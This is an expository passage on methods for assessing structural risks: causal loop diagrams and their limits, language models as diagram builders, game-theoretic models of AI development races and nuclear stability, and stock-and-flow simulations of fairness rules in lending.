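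The checklist's weakness is its breadth. Kilian describes the framework as a simplification, and almost any human motive fits under one of the three drivers. Physical facts, such as how long maize keeps or takes to grow, don't fit under any of them, so the checklist would not have helped anyone find the delay in planting. It also doesn't prevent one-sidedness. Both loops that Kilian labels in an example diagram, one about the spread of information and one about unequal power, are reinforcing.

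### Other ways to draw the map

The people who map a system's causal pathways may know less about them than the people the system affects. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from American health care. Companies had built a widely used tool to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help, and the tool used past spending to measure need. Black patients tended to spend less because they had poorer access to care, so the tool often missed how ill they were and denied them the extra help. The designers had left out the causal link from access to spending. Martin and colleagues think Black patients would probably have pointed out this link if they had helped to define the problem.

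Their remedy is community-based system dynamics, in which modellers teach the people affected to draw and revise the diagrams instead of just interviewing them. In region X, smallholders might explain that families in debt have to sell at harvest time whatever the forecast, which would weaken the hoarding loop. The modellers still have a lot of influence. In *Community Co-Design of Regional Actions for Children’s Nutritional Health Combining Indigenous Knowledge*, adults and young people worked on separate maps. The modellers then merged similar ideas and discarded some variables that did not fit with any other diagram, and could easily have lost a real cause that only one group had noticed.

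Engineers have a more disciplined method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then asks how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long. For example, a ministry that controls grain reserves could release them too late because it waited for the harvest figures, or ban exports because of a wrong forecast.

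Going through the possibilities one by one makes the analyst less likely to overlook a dull but dangerous failure. STPA suits the ministry. It also suits the question of who supervises an AI model, and Simon Mylius applied it to that question in 2025. It is harder to use on the world maize market, where millions of people set the price together and there is no controller.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a three-level framework for environmental harm. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power and weak regulation, form the top level. They feed amplification mechanisms, such as the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. These mechanisms produce observable impacts, such as depleted resources or the loss of local knowledge.

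Schön and colleagues also describe a cycle among the structural conditions. Powerful companies weaken regulation, weak regulation leaves market pressure unchecked, market pressure encourages secrecy, and secrecy makes everyone more dependent on the companies. If the variable is the strength of regulation, two of the links have minus signs, so the cycle is reinforcing. An assessor would want to look for balancing loops too, such as public anger that leads to stricter rules.

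The framework would add some useful questions to the maize map. One expert interviewed for the study feared that AI would encourage unsustainable overproduction by making farming more efficient. Schön and colleagues also report a concern that models trained on data from large industrial farms would give bad advice to small ones, in which case the forecast might be least reliable for the people with the most to lose. These are only suggestions about where to look, because the framework rests on a literature review whose sources one author selected and on six interviews that Schön and colleagues describe as illustrations.

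### How far maps agree

A causal loop diagram can contain false links, and an arrow from a crop forecast to a war looks just as solid as one from rain to harvest. In the maize example, the link from high prices to export bans has a precedent in 2008, but Schim van der Loeff and colleagues give no precedent for a country annexing farmland because of a forecast. To show this difference honestly, a map would need to note the evidence for each arrow and what would count against it.

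*Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a study of farming in Ethiopia, shows one way to screen causal links. The researchers kept a link only if at least three participants had reported it and it had come up in at least two sessions, and they recorded the rejected links in a separate file. This rule removes one person's pet theory but not a mistake that everyone shares, and it may remove something that only one person was in a position to know.

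Arrows also don't show the size of an effect, so hoarding a little grain and hoarding a lot get the same plus sign. Some modellers therefore give each link a weight between −1 and 1, producing a fuzzy cognitive map. *Beyond DAGs* (2019) does this for the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. It says that other analysts reading the same text might choose different weights but should agree more about the signs. When the researchers replaced the weights with cruder ones, the map predicted peace in about 15 per cent of starting situations instead of about 20 per cent. The overall result was similar, which is mildly reassuring, but the test didn't vary the choice of links, which people disagree about most.

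Pluchinotta and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people explaining the same thing often name similar factors but connect them differently, and warn that two people who mention the same factor may not agree about what it does. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives an example close to the maize case. Two experts on famine agree that rainfall affects crop yields, but one thinks political conflict can cause famine directly, while the other thinks it does so only indirectly. The difference matters to an aid agency because, if conflict acts only through an intermediate step, protecting that step would be enough to break the connection.

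People can disagree even about a single chain of causes. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), argumentation experts judged 36 chains that an AI model had written to link causes to effects in climate change debates. Their agreement on whether a chain was valid was 0.084, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they said they were confident they could construct valid chains themselves. The study was small and used short texts, and people who knew the subject well might have agreed more. Still, a structural assessment combines many such chains, so readers should not treat one team's map as the only reasonable one.

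Bringing people together helps to some extent. Pluchinotta and colleagues cite research in which participants' factors, links and loops became more alike when they met as a group. They may have learned from one another or given way to whoever spoke most. It seems better to have two teams draw maps separately before they meet, and to keep both maps. If an assessor's recommendation holds on both, the disagreement matters less.

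Even a causal map that everyone accepts has limited uses. *Understanding the links between human health, ecosystem health, and food systems*, which used loop diagrams to study small island states, recommends them mainly for forming hypotheses, because they are difficult to turn into statistical models. Readers also disagree about what large diagrams are for. *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research* describes a workshop where researchers discussed a well-known British government map of the causes of obesity. Some valued it as a way of communicating, while others thought that, despite its many arrows, it was too simple and missed the point.

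### Language models as map-makers

Language models can now produce a causal loop diagram from a page of text in minutes. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on sentences about invented things, such as "the more of these there are, the fewer of those", so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Two models recovered every relationship in all 24 tests, but the average score was about half. One model found all the links but mislabelled positive links as negative when the sentence described a decrease, a mistake that human beginners also make.

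Schoenberg and colleagues also asked the models to explain the American Revolution and road rage, with instructions about how many variables and loops to include. The best model passed 15 of these 18 tests. When the strongest models failed, it was usually because they drew too few feedback loops, a serious fault because the diagrams are meant to show those loops.

A year later, Leitch (2026) ran a wider set of 53 tests in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, and the best model passed 47. It passed all 24 tests of turning a description into a diagram but only one of the three that called for more careful causal reasoning, and no model passed more than two of those. Three tests are too few to prove much. Every model had trouble with a passage in which one thing affected another through a step the text did not mention, which is more telling because indirect effects often work this way.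 When the instructions set an upper limit on what the diagram could contain, the models that companies offer online invented extra links in a third of the tests.

Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and would probably score higher. But a perfect score would show only that a model can copy the causal claims in a text accurately. If the text says that a crop forecast will cause a war, an accurate diagram will have an arrow from the forecast to the war.

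Extra links are a problem even when they look sensible. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared maps that a language model drew from psychotherapy patients' accounts with maps by two human annotators, who agreed with each other only modestly. The model's maps averaged 1.06 triangles (sets of three connected variables), against 0.40 and 0.14 for the two annotators. The model had considered every possible pair of variables, and experts generally found its additional links plausible. In a structural assessment, searching every pair might reveal a balancing loop that a human team missed, but someone would still have to find out which of the plausible links are real.

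Language models also learn mostly from written text, which Schoenberg and colleagues note may leave out children, older adults, indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access. The smallholders of region X could well be among those left out. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes an assistant that translates loop diagrams into ordinary language and back, so that people with no training in the notation can question a map and change it. With such an assistant, a farmer could point out that the grain in the village store will not last five years.

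## Modelling incentives between competitors

A causal map can show that one company's haste puts pressure on its rivals, but not whether they will give in. To judge that, an assessor needs to model what each company gains or loses by its choice, given what the others do, and game theory provides such models. The players are the decision-makers, here companies or states. A player's payoff is a number for how much the player values an outcome, whether for money, power or safety. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Some equilibria are bad for everyone, and these matter most to a structural assessment because no player can escape one alone.

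### Two developers and a prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. A fast developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time, and two developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A careful winner's system never causes a disaster, but a fast winner's does 20 per cent of the time, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 50.

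If both are careful, each has an even chance of the prize, so each expects 50. If only one is fast, it has a 72 per cent chance of winning without a disaster (0.9 × 0.8), and there is an 18 per cent chance of disaster (0.9 × 0.2). Subtracting the expected loss from disaster, it expects 72 − 9, or 63. Its careful rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning and the same expected loss, so it expects 10 − 9, or 1. If both are fast, each expects 40 − 10, or 30.

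| Payoff to a developer that is | if its rival is careful | if its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 1 |
| Fast | 63 | 30 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose to be fast, and each gets 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. The risk of disaster is then 20 per cent, even though neither developer wants a disaster or has miscalculated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, but would both do better if both stayed silent. If only one developer becomes careful, it loses almost all of its payoff and lowers the risk only to 18 per cent.

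Now suppose that a court charges the winner an amount L whenever its system causes a disaster. A fast developer with a careful rival expects 63 − 0.18L, which is less than the 50 it would expect from being careful once L is above about 72. Mutual care is then stable. Mutual haste is also stable until L reaches 290, when the 30 − 0.1L that each developer expects falls below the 1 it would expect from switching to care. Between 72 and 290 the developers are in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Above 290, care is always the better choice, but a penalty that large is nearly three times the prize, and a company that has just caused a disaster might be unable to pay it.

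Increasing every developer's loss from a disaster encourages care much less effectively than liability does. Without liability, mutual care becomes stable if each developer's loss rises from 50 to about 122, but a developer with a fast rival will stay fast until the loss reaches 1,500. That developer's risk of disaster is 18 per cent if it is careful and 20 per cent if it is not, so its choice makes little difference. Liability has more effect because only the developer that caused the disaster pays.

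### The effect of knowing more about rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher μ is, the more capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

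In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(en), which means that doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

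Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. In the table, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Safety cannot exceed 1, and the risk formulas apply when μ is low enough that every possible winner chooses a safety level below 1. The percentages use the full formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster at low μ | Two teams | Five teams |
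|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, a safe race becomes dangerous when teams know their own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous varies. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

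The result depends on each team making a single choice that it cannot change later. Real developers can watch one another and respond, and when they do, information can make a race safer.

### When rivals would slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they increase their capabilities at any moment, up to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

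The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would occur if both firms raced from the threshold onwards. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, both racing and restraint are equilibria. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

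Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with these values and a hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead would earn more if both firms slowed down for good. But if it expects its rival to race regardless, it races too, because racing at once earns it 0.3448 per unit of current profit and slowing down for a while earns it 0.3396. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and makes restraint easier to sustain.

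Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival notices and retaliates. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy has the opposite effect, so an assessor has to judge which model fits better. The model in which rivals can respond seems closer for companies that release new AI systems several times a year.

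Models of states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) also seem to contradict one another. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, with a payoff of A for the first to build AGI and B for the other. A country that keeps to its normal pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game and could agree to hold back.

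Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no catastrophe is large enough to deter competitors from racing, because the winner and loser both bear the loss, so it cancels out when a player compares its options. Tan even finds that a larger potential catastrophe widens the "suicide region", his term for the conditions under which rational players deploy a system with negative expected value.

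As in Tan's model, c cancels out in the model of Abraham and colleagues once the rival has accelerated, since both countries will bear it anyway. The difference is that Abraham and colleagues start with countries that have yet to choose, while Tan starts with a race already under way. A large shared danger can therefore keep a race from starting, but it is much less useful for stopping one. Tan proposes making the developer liable and sharing the prize, which reduces the incentive to race.

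*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple way to estimate how high the risk must be before building the AI alone is worse than neither side building it. Suppose that winning is worth W, losing control of the AI is a loss of D, and the outcome is worth zero if neither side builds it. Building it alone then has a negative expected value if the probability of losing control is above W/(W + D). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the threshold is 10 per cent. The post concludes that an agreement to pause is possible at levels of risk that several heads of AI companies publicly accept, though each side would still need a way to check that the other had paused.

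Unequal rivals are a further difficulty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds four possible outcomes for two states. Both may pause, both may race, or both may be willing to pause only if they trust each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. Uncertainty about who would win makes a pause more attractive in the model.

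### Safety against performance

In practice, developers also have to divide a budget between safety and performance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it increases the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

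*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can help or harm safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional computing. It also finds that subsidizing a single developer can improve safety if the subsidy is large enough to discourage the others from risky competition.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the interaction between a company that develops a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In this model, weak rules that bind only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules would. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance together, because each company can then rely on the other to meet its standard.

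*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI companies from the automation of machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to cover this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. If they continued to race but each had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance would fall only to 53.6 per cent. A company that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less than the common limit, because its rivals would only partly slow down.

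The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces the assumed racing speed. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition would reproduce it. The comparison between policies is more informative than any single number, but it rests on the same assumptions.

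### Nuclear forces and the security dilemma

States have no court above them to impose liability. They also face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others, who arm in response and leave everyone less safe. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, a navy might use AI to track submarines near its own coast, but a rival that relies on submarine-launched missiles to retaliate after an attack would see a tool for destroying them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe raise a similar worry about cyber operations, where states may feel pressure to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins.

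*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives payoffs for a nuclear crisis between two states. Each state gets 0 if both hold back. If only one strikes, it gets −2, because the victim retaliates with what it has left, and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Holding back is the better choice unless a state believes there is more than a two in three chance that the other is about to strike. Suppose AI makes it easier to find the victim's remaining missiles, so that a state that strikes first gets −0.5 instead of −2. Striking is then the better choice if a state believes that chance is more than one in three. Each state also knows that the other now needs less suspicion to attack.

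Several later works, including *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), raise Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern that AI could expose hidden submarines and missile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts too quickly for a response. Governments might not be able to adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first of America's new missile submarines, begun in 2020, is due to be finished in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century.

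The main counterargument is that a disarming strike has to succeed almost completely. Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that an attacker would have to pinpoint all of its rival's nuclear weapons to destroy them in one blow. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, takes the danger seriously but lists demanding conditions. The attacker must destroy submarines and mobile launchers while also preventing a launch on warning, which is a launch based on sensor data before any warhead has landed. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each. If those chances are independent, the attacker finds all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, and a single surviving submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. But the chances might not be independent, since a new kind of sensor could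 reveal every submarine at once.

AI might also help defenders. Optimists cited in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) expect it to make early-warning systems more accurate, which would reduce the risk of a false alarm starting a war.

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if AI never makes one possible. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) conclude that states afraid of falling behind may automate more of their nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Either would make it harder to catch an error like the one in 1983, when a partly automated Soviet system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. This fear seems a more pressing concern than the capability itself, because it requires only that governments believe their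 submarines might become visible.

### What players and developers do

The models assume that players calculate correctly, but people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

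Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe move were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. Every pair was competing, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without a rival. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas most of the models involve a shared disaster.

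Evidence from AI companies is harder to interpret. The companies say they feel competitive pressure. Abraham and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he said was necessary to win the race to AGI. Tan cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other companies in 2024 because they believed the companies were putting release dates ahead of safety. Their resignations show a serious disagreement, but not how much safety work the companies dropped.

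At least one company has made its safety commitments conditional on its rivals' conduct. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This fits a coordination game, in which how careful each player is depends on how careful the other is. The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

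In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The models predict such statements, since a company in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game can want a common limit without being willing to slow down alone. But a company might also make them if it expected no agreement or, as critics of government intervention suspect, if it hoped that new rules would protect it from smaller competitors.

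That month, six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The companies accepted the commitments that least harmed their competitive position, although competition law may also have made it risky for them to agree among themselves to limit speed.

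### Can talk of a race create one?

Some critics argue that calling AI development a race encourages people to treat it as one. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh raised this concern in 2018, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite them among researchers who argue that race rhetoric and strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible development. The rhetoric already affects policy debates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

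The two-developer example shows when the objection holds. With no liability, talk of a race has no effect, because each developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. With a liability of 150, a developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too, and by being fast otherwise. Persuading both developers that the other is racing would then be enough to start a race, much as the crop forecast helps cause a shortage by prompting hoarding.

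Talk can also lead competitors to overvalue the prize. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If the developers in the example valued the prize at 40 instead of 100, mutual care would be stable without liability. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might do better than the first by learning from its efforts, which would make this a different game.

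The advantage of speed matters just as much. The example assumes that a fast developer beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. Any figure above about 71 per cent produces a prisoner's dilemma. A figure between about 64 and 71 per cent produces a coordination game, and below about 64 per cent care is always the better choice, even with no liability and the full prize of 100. Nobody has measured this figure for real AI companies, and it may differ between a product launch and a race to AGI. The weakness of one-sided restraint depends less on the size of the prize, because a developer that is careful alone reduces the risk only to the extent that it can still win. An assessor who cannot estimate the odds or the prize can still report the values at which the conclusion would change, and ask the companies' engineers how much time their safety work takes.

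## Simulating feedback over time

To find out how several feedback loops play out together, an assessor has to put numbers on the arrows of a causal loop diagram and have a computer calculate the results year by year. A payoff table shows where competitors are likely to settle, but neither it nor the diagram alone shows how long they take to get there or what happens on the way.

Suppose an alarming crop forecast raises the price of maize to 10 per cent above normal. Each year, hoarding increases this price rise by half, while extra planting subtracts 60 per cent of the price rise farmers saw when they sowed. If the new crop reached the market at once, each year's price rise would be 90 per cent of the last, and the price would slowly return to normal. If the crop takes two years longer to arrive, the price rise grows to 15 per cent, then 22.5 per cent, and peaks at about 37 per cent in the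 sixth year. By the twelfth year there is a glut and the price is below normal. The diagram has the same loops and link strengths in both cases, so the delay alone accounts for the difference.

Martin and colleagues write that tracking a system over time takes too much mental effort for all but the simplest models. System dynamics grew out of this difficulty. In the 1950s, supply chain managers could not explain why their inventories and orders kept swinging up and down. Jay Forrester's simulations showed that the managers were causing the swings by ignoring the feedback from their own decisions.

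### Stocks and flows

A stock-and-flow model simulates quantities that accumulate or drain over time, such as grain in a warehouse or borrowers at a bank. The quantities are stocks, and the processes that fill or drain them are flows. At any time t, a stock S equals its starting value plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out:

S(t) = S₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (inflow − outflow) dt

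Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers and makes 250 new loans a year. To find how many borrowers finish repaying each year, Martin and colleagues multiply the number of borrowers by the probability of repayment and divide by the length of the loan. With a probability of 0.8 and five-year loans, 160 borrowers finish repaying in the first year (1,000 × 0.8 / 5). If defaults follow the same pattern, another 40 default (1,000 × 0.2 / 5). The number of borrowers therefore grows by 50 in the first year. It grows by 40 in the second, because more borrowers leave as the total rises, and it levels off at 1,250, when 250 leave each year.

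If the lender had offered ten-year loans instead, only 100 borrowers would have left in the first year, 20 of them by defaulting, and the stock would have moved toward 2,500.

### Two loan policies with the same profit

Martin and colleagues built a model of this kind with two stocks, the number of borrowers and their average credit score. In the reinforcing loop, repayments raise the score, which leads to more loans and more repayments. In the balancing loop, defaults lower the score, which leads to fewer loans and fewer defaults. The model's two groups start with an average score of 550 and differ only in their probability of repaying, which is 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B.

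The simulation runs for 20 years. In year 10 the lender tries to widen access to credit while raising its profits, either by halving the credit score it requires or by giving longer loans to people with lower scores. Both policies raise profits by almost the same amount, so the lender would have no reason to prefer one to the other based on profits alone.

After the lender halves the required score, group A's average score rises and group B falls further behind. The lower requirement brings in more borrowers who are no more likely to repay, so defaults increase, and each default carries a heavy penalty. With longer loans, both groups' scores improve and group B's improves more, although a gap remains. Longer loans slow the rate of default and give borrowers more time to build up their scores through monthly payments.

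In Martin and colleagues' graph, the curves for a lender that changes nothing follow almost the same paths as those for a lender that adopts the lower requirement, so the gap would have widened about as much anyway. The lower requirement fails to help group B, but the simulation gives little support to their claim that it appears to disadvantage the group.

They conclude from this contrast that changes to a system's structure tend to have larger long-term effects than changes to its numbers. Halving the required score changes a number in the model, while tying the length of a loan to the borrower's score adds a new balancing loop. One invented example can't establish the general claim, but it suggests that an assessor should try out policies that add or remove a loop.

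The example contains no real loans. Its measure of success, the credit score, is questionable because it doesn't record the extra interest that borrowers usually pay on longer loans. Martin and colleagues ask whether a modeller should track credit scores or people's financial well-being. The repayment probabilities also never change, so nobody in the model can use a loan to get a better job and become a safer borrower.

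### When a fairness rule helps and when it harms

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, had already used a simpler model to show that a rule meant to protect a group can lower its credit scores. They follow the effects of lending for a single step. If π(x) is the share of a group with credit score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in a borrower's score, then the group's average score changes by:

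Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. A borrower with a repayment probability of ρ can therefore expect a change of 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan can expect a profit only if ρ is above 0.8. Banks in this model are therefore more cautious than is best for their customers, and a rule that makes them lend more could help those customers.

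In a hypothetical example, a protected group has five equal parts, with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of the group with loans | Repayment probability of the last fifth added | Expected change in their scores | Change in the whole group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
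| 60% | 0.6 | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −60.0 | −10.5 |

Without any rule, the bank lends to 20 per cent of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. A rule that raises lending to between 20 and 50 per cent increases the average by more than that. Between 50 and 82.5 per cent, the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points. At 82.5 per cent the gains and losses cancel out, and above that the rule lowers the average score of the group it is meant to protect.

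One common rule, demographic parity, makes the bank lend to the same share of each group. The bank then picks a compromise rate, which depends more on the larger group. If the protected group is a small minority, the bank barely changes the majority's rate and raises the minority's to match, possibly far beyond the harm threshold. Another rule, equality of opportunity, makes the bank lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. It often leads to more cautious lending, but it can make the bank lend less to the protected group than it would for profit alone. Liu and colleagues found that either rule can do harm in cases where the other does good.

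They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity did not. When it lost ten times as much, neither rule did harm, because the bank was so cautious that even its equalised lending stayed below the threshold. To predict these results, a regulator would have needed to know the repayment rate at each score and the bank's losses from default, not just the wording of the rules.

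### Other assumptions, other conclusions

Liu and colleagues assume that being refused a loan leaves a person no worse off. They also stop after one round, arguing that changes in the wider economy may matter more than the lender's policy over longer periods.

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, drop both assumptions. In their model, lending continues indefinitely, and being refused credit moves a group towards a fixed base level of repayment. A lender that maximises its returns from each group separately can then cause the better-off group to pull ahead and the worse-off group to decline. Every fairness rule in the family they study, including the two above, eventually brings the groups to the same average, but with some lending thresholds both groups end up below where they started.

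The two models also give different results when the lender misjudges borrowers. Liu and colleagues find that when a bank underestimates how many people in the protected group will repay, the case for a fairness rule gets stronger, because the bank was lending too little to begin with. Williams and Kolter find that if the lender misjudges the two groups by different amounts, no fairness rule will ever make the groups equal, except in trivial cases. These results are compatible, because a rule can improve a group's position without closing the gap.

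Lenders normally regard fairness as a cost. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when that cost disappears once lending decisions have changed the borrowers. Their simulated lender gives fairness a weight between 0 (only its own losses count) and 1 (only fairness counts), then uses existing data to choose the best policy for that weight. Loans and refusals change people's scores, and the same people apply again.

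The answer depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point. If accepting such an applicant from the disadvantaged group means that they cost the lender less next time, on average, than if they had been refused, then a lender that gives fairness little or no weight has made a mistake even by its own standards. Some higher weight would have made at least one side better off and neither worse off.

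Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the credit data Liu and colleagues had used. A default subtracted 150 points and a refusal subtracted 50. When a repaid loan added 75 points, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a mistake in this sense. At that weight, the lender accepted Black applicants with scores as low as about 580, instead of 655, and treated white applicants as before. When a repaid loan added 150 points, the threshold rose to 0.27 and the lender accepted Black applicants with scores as low as about 550.

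This holds when fairness is defined only by how the worse-off group fares. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead defined fairness as a small gap between the groups, the lender narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, and its losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

They also found that the accuracy of a lender's predictions can be a misleading measure of success, because it can improve when borrowers become worse off. In an extreme case where repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's score, lending to more Black applicants made the lender more accurate. The new borrowers often defaulted, which lowered their scores, and the lender could then correctly refuse them.

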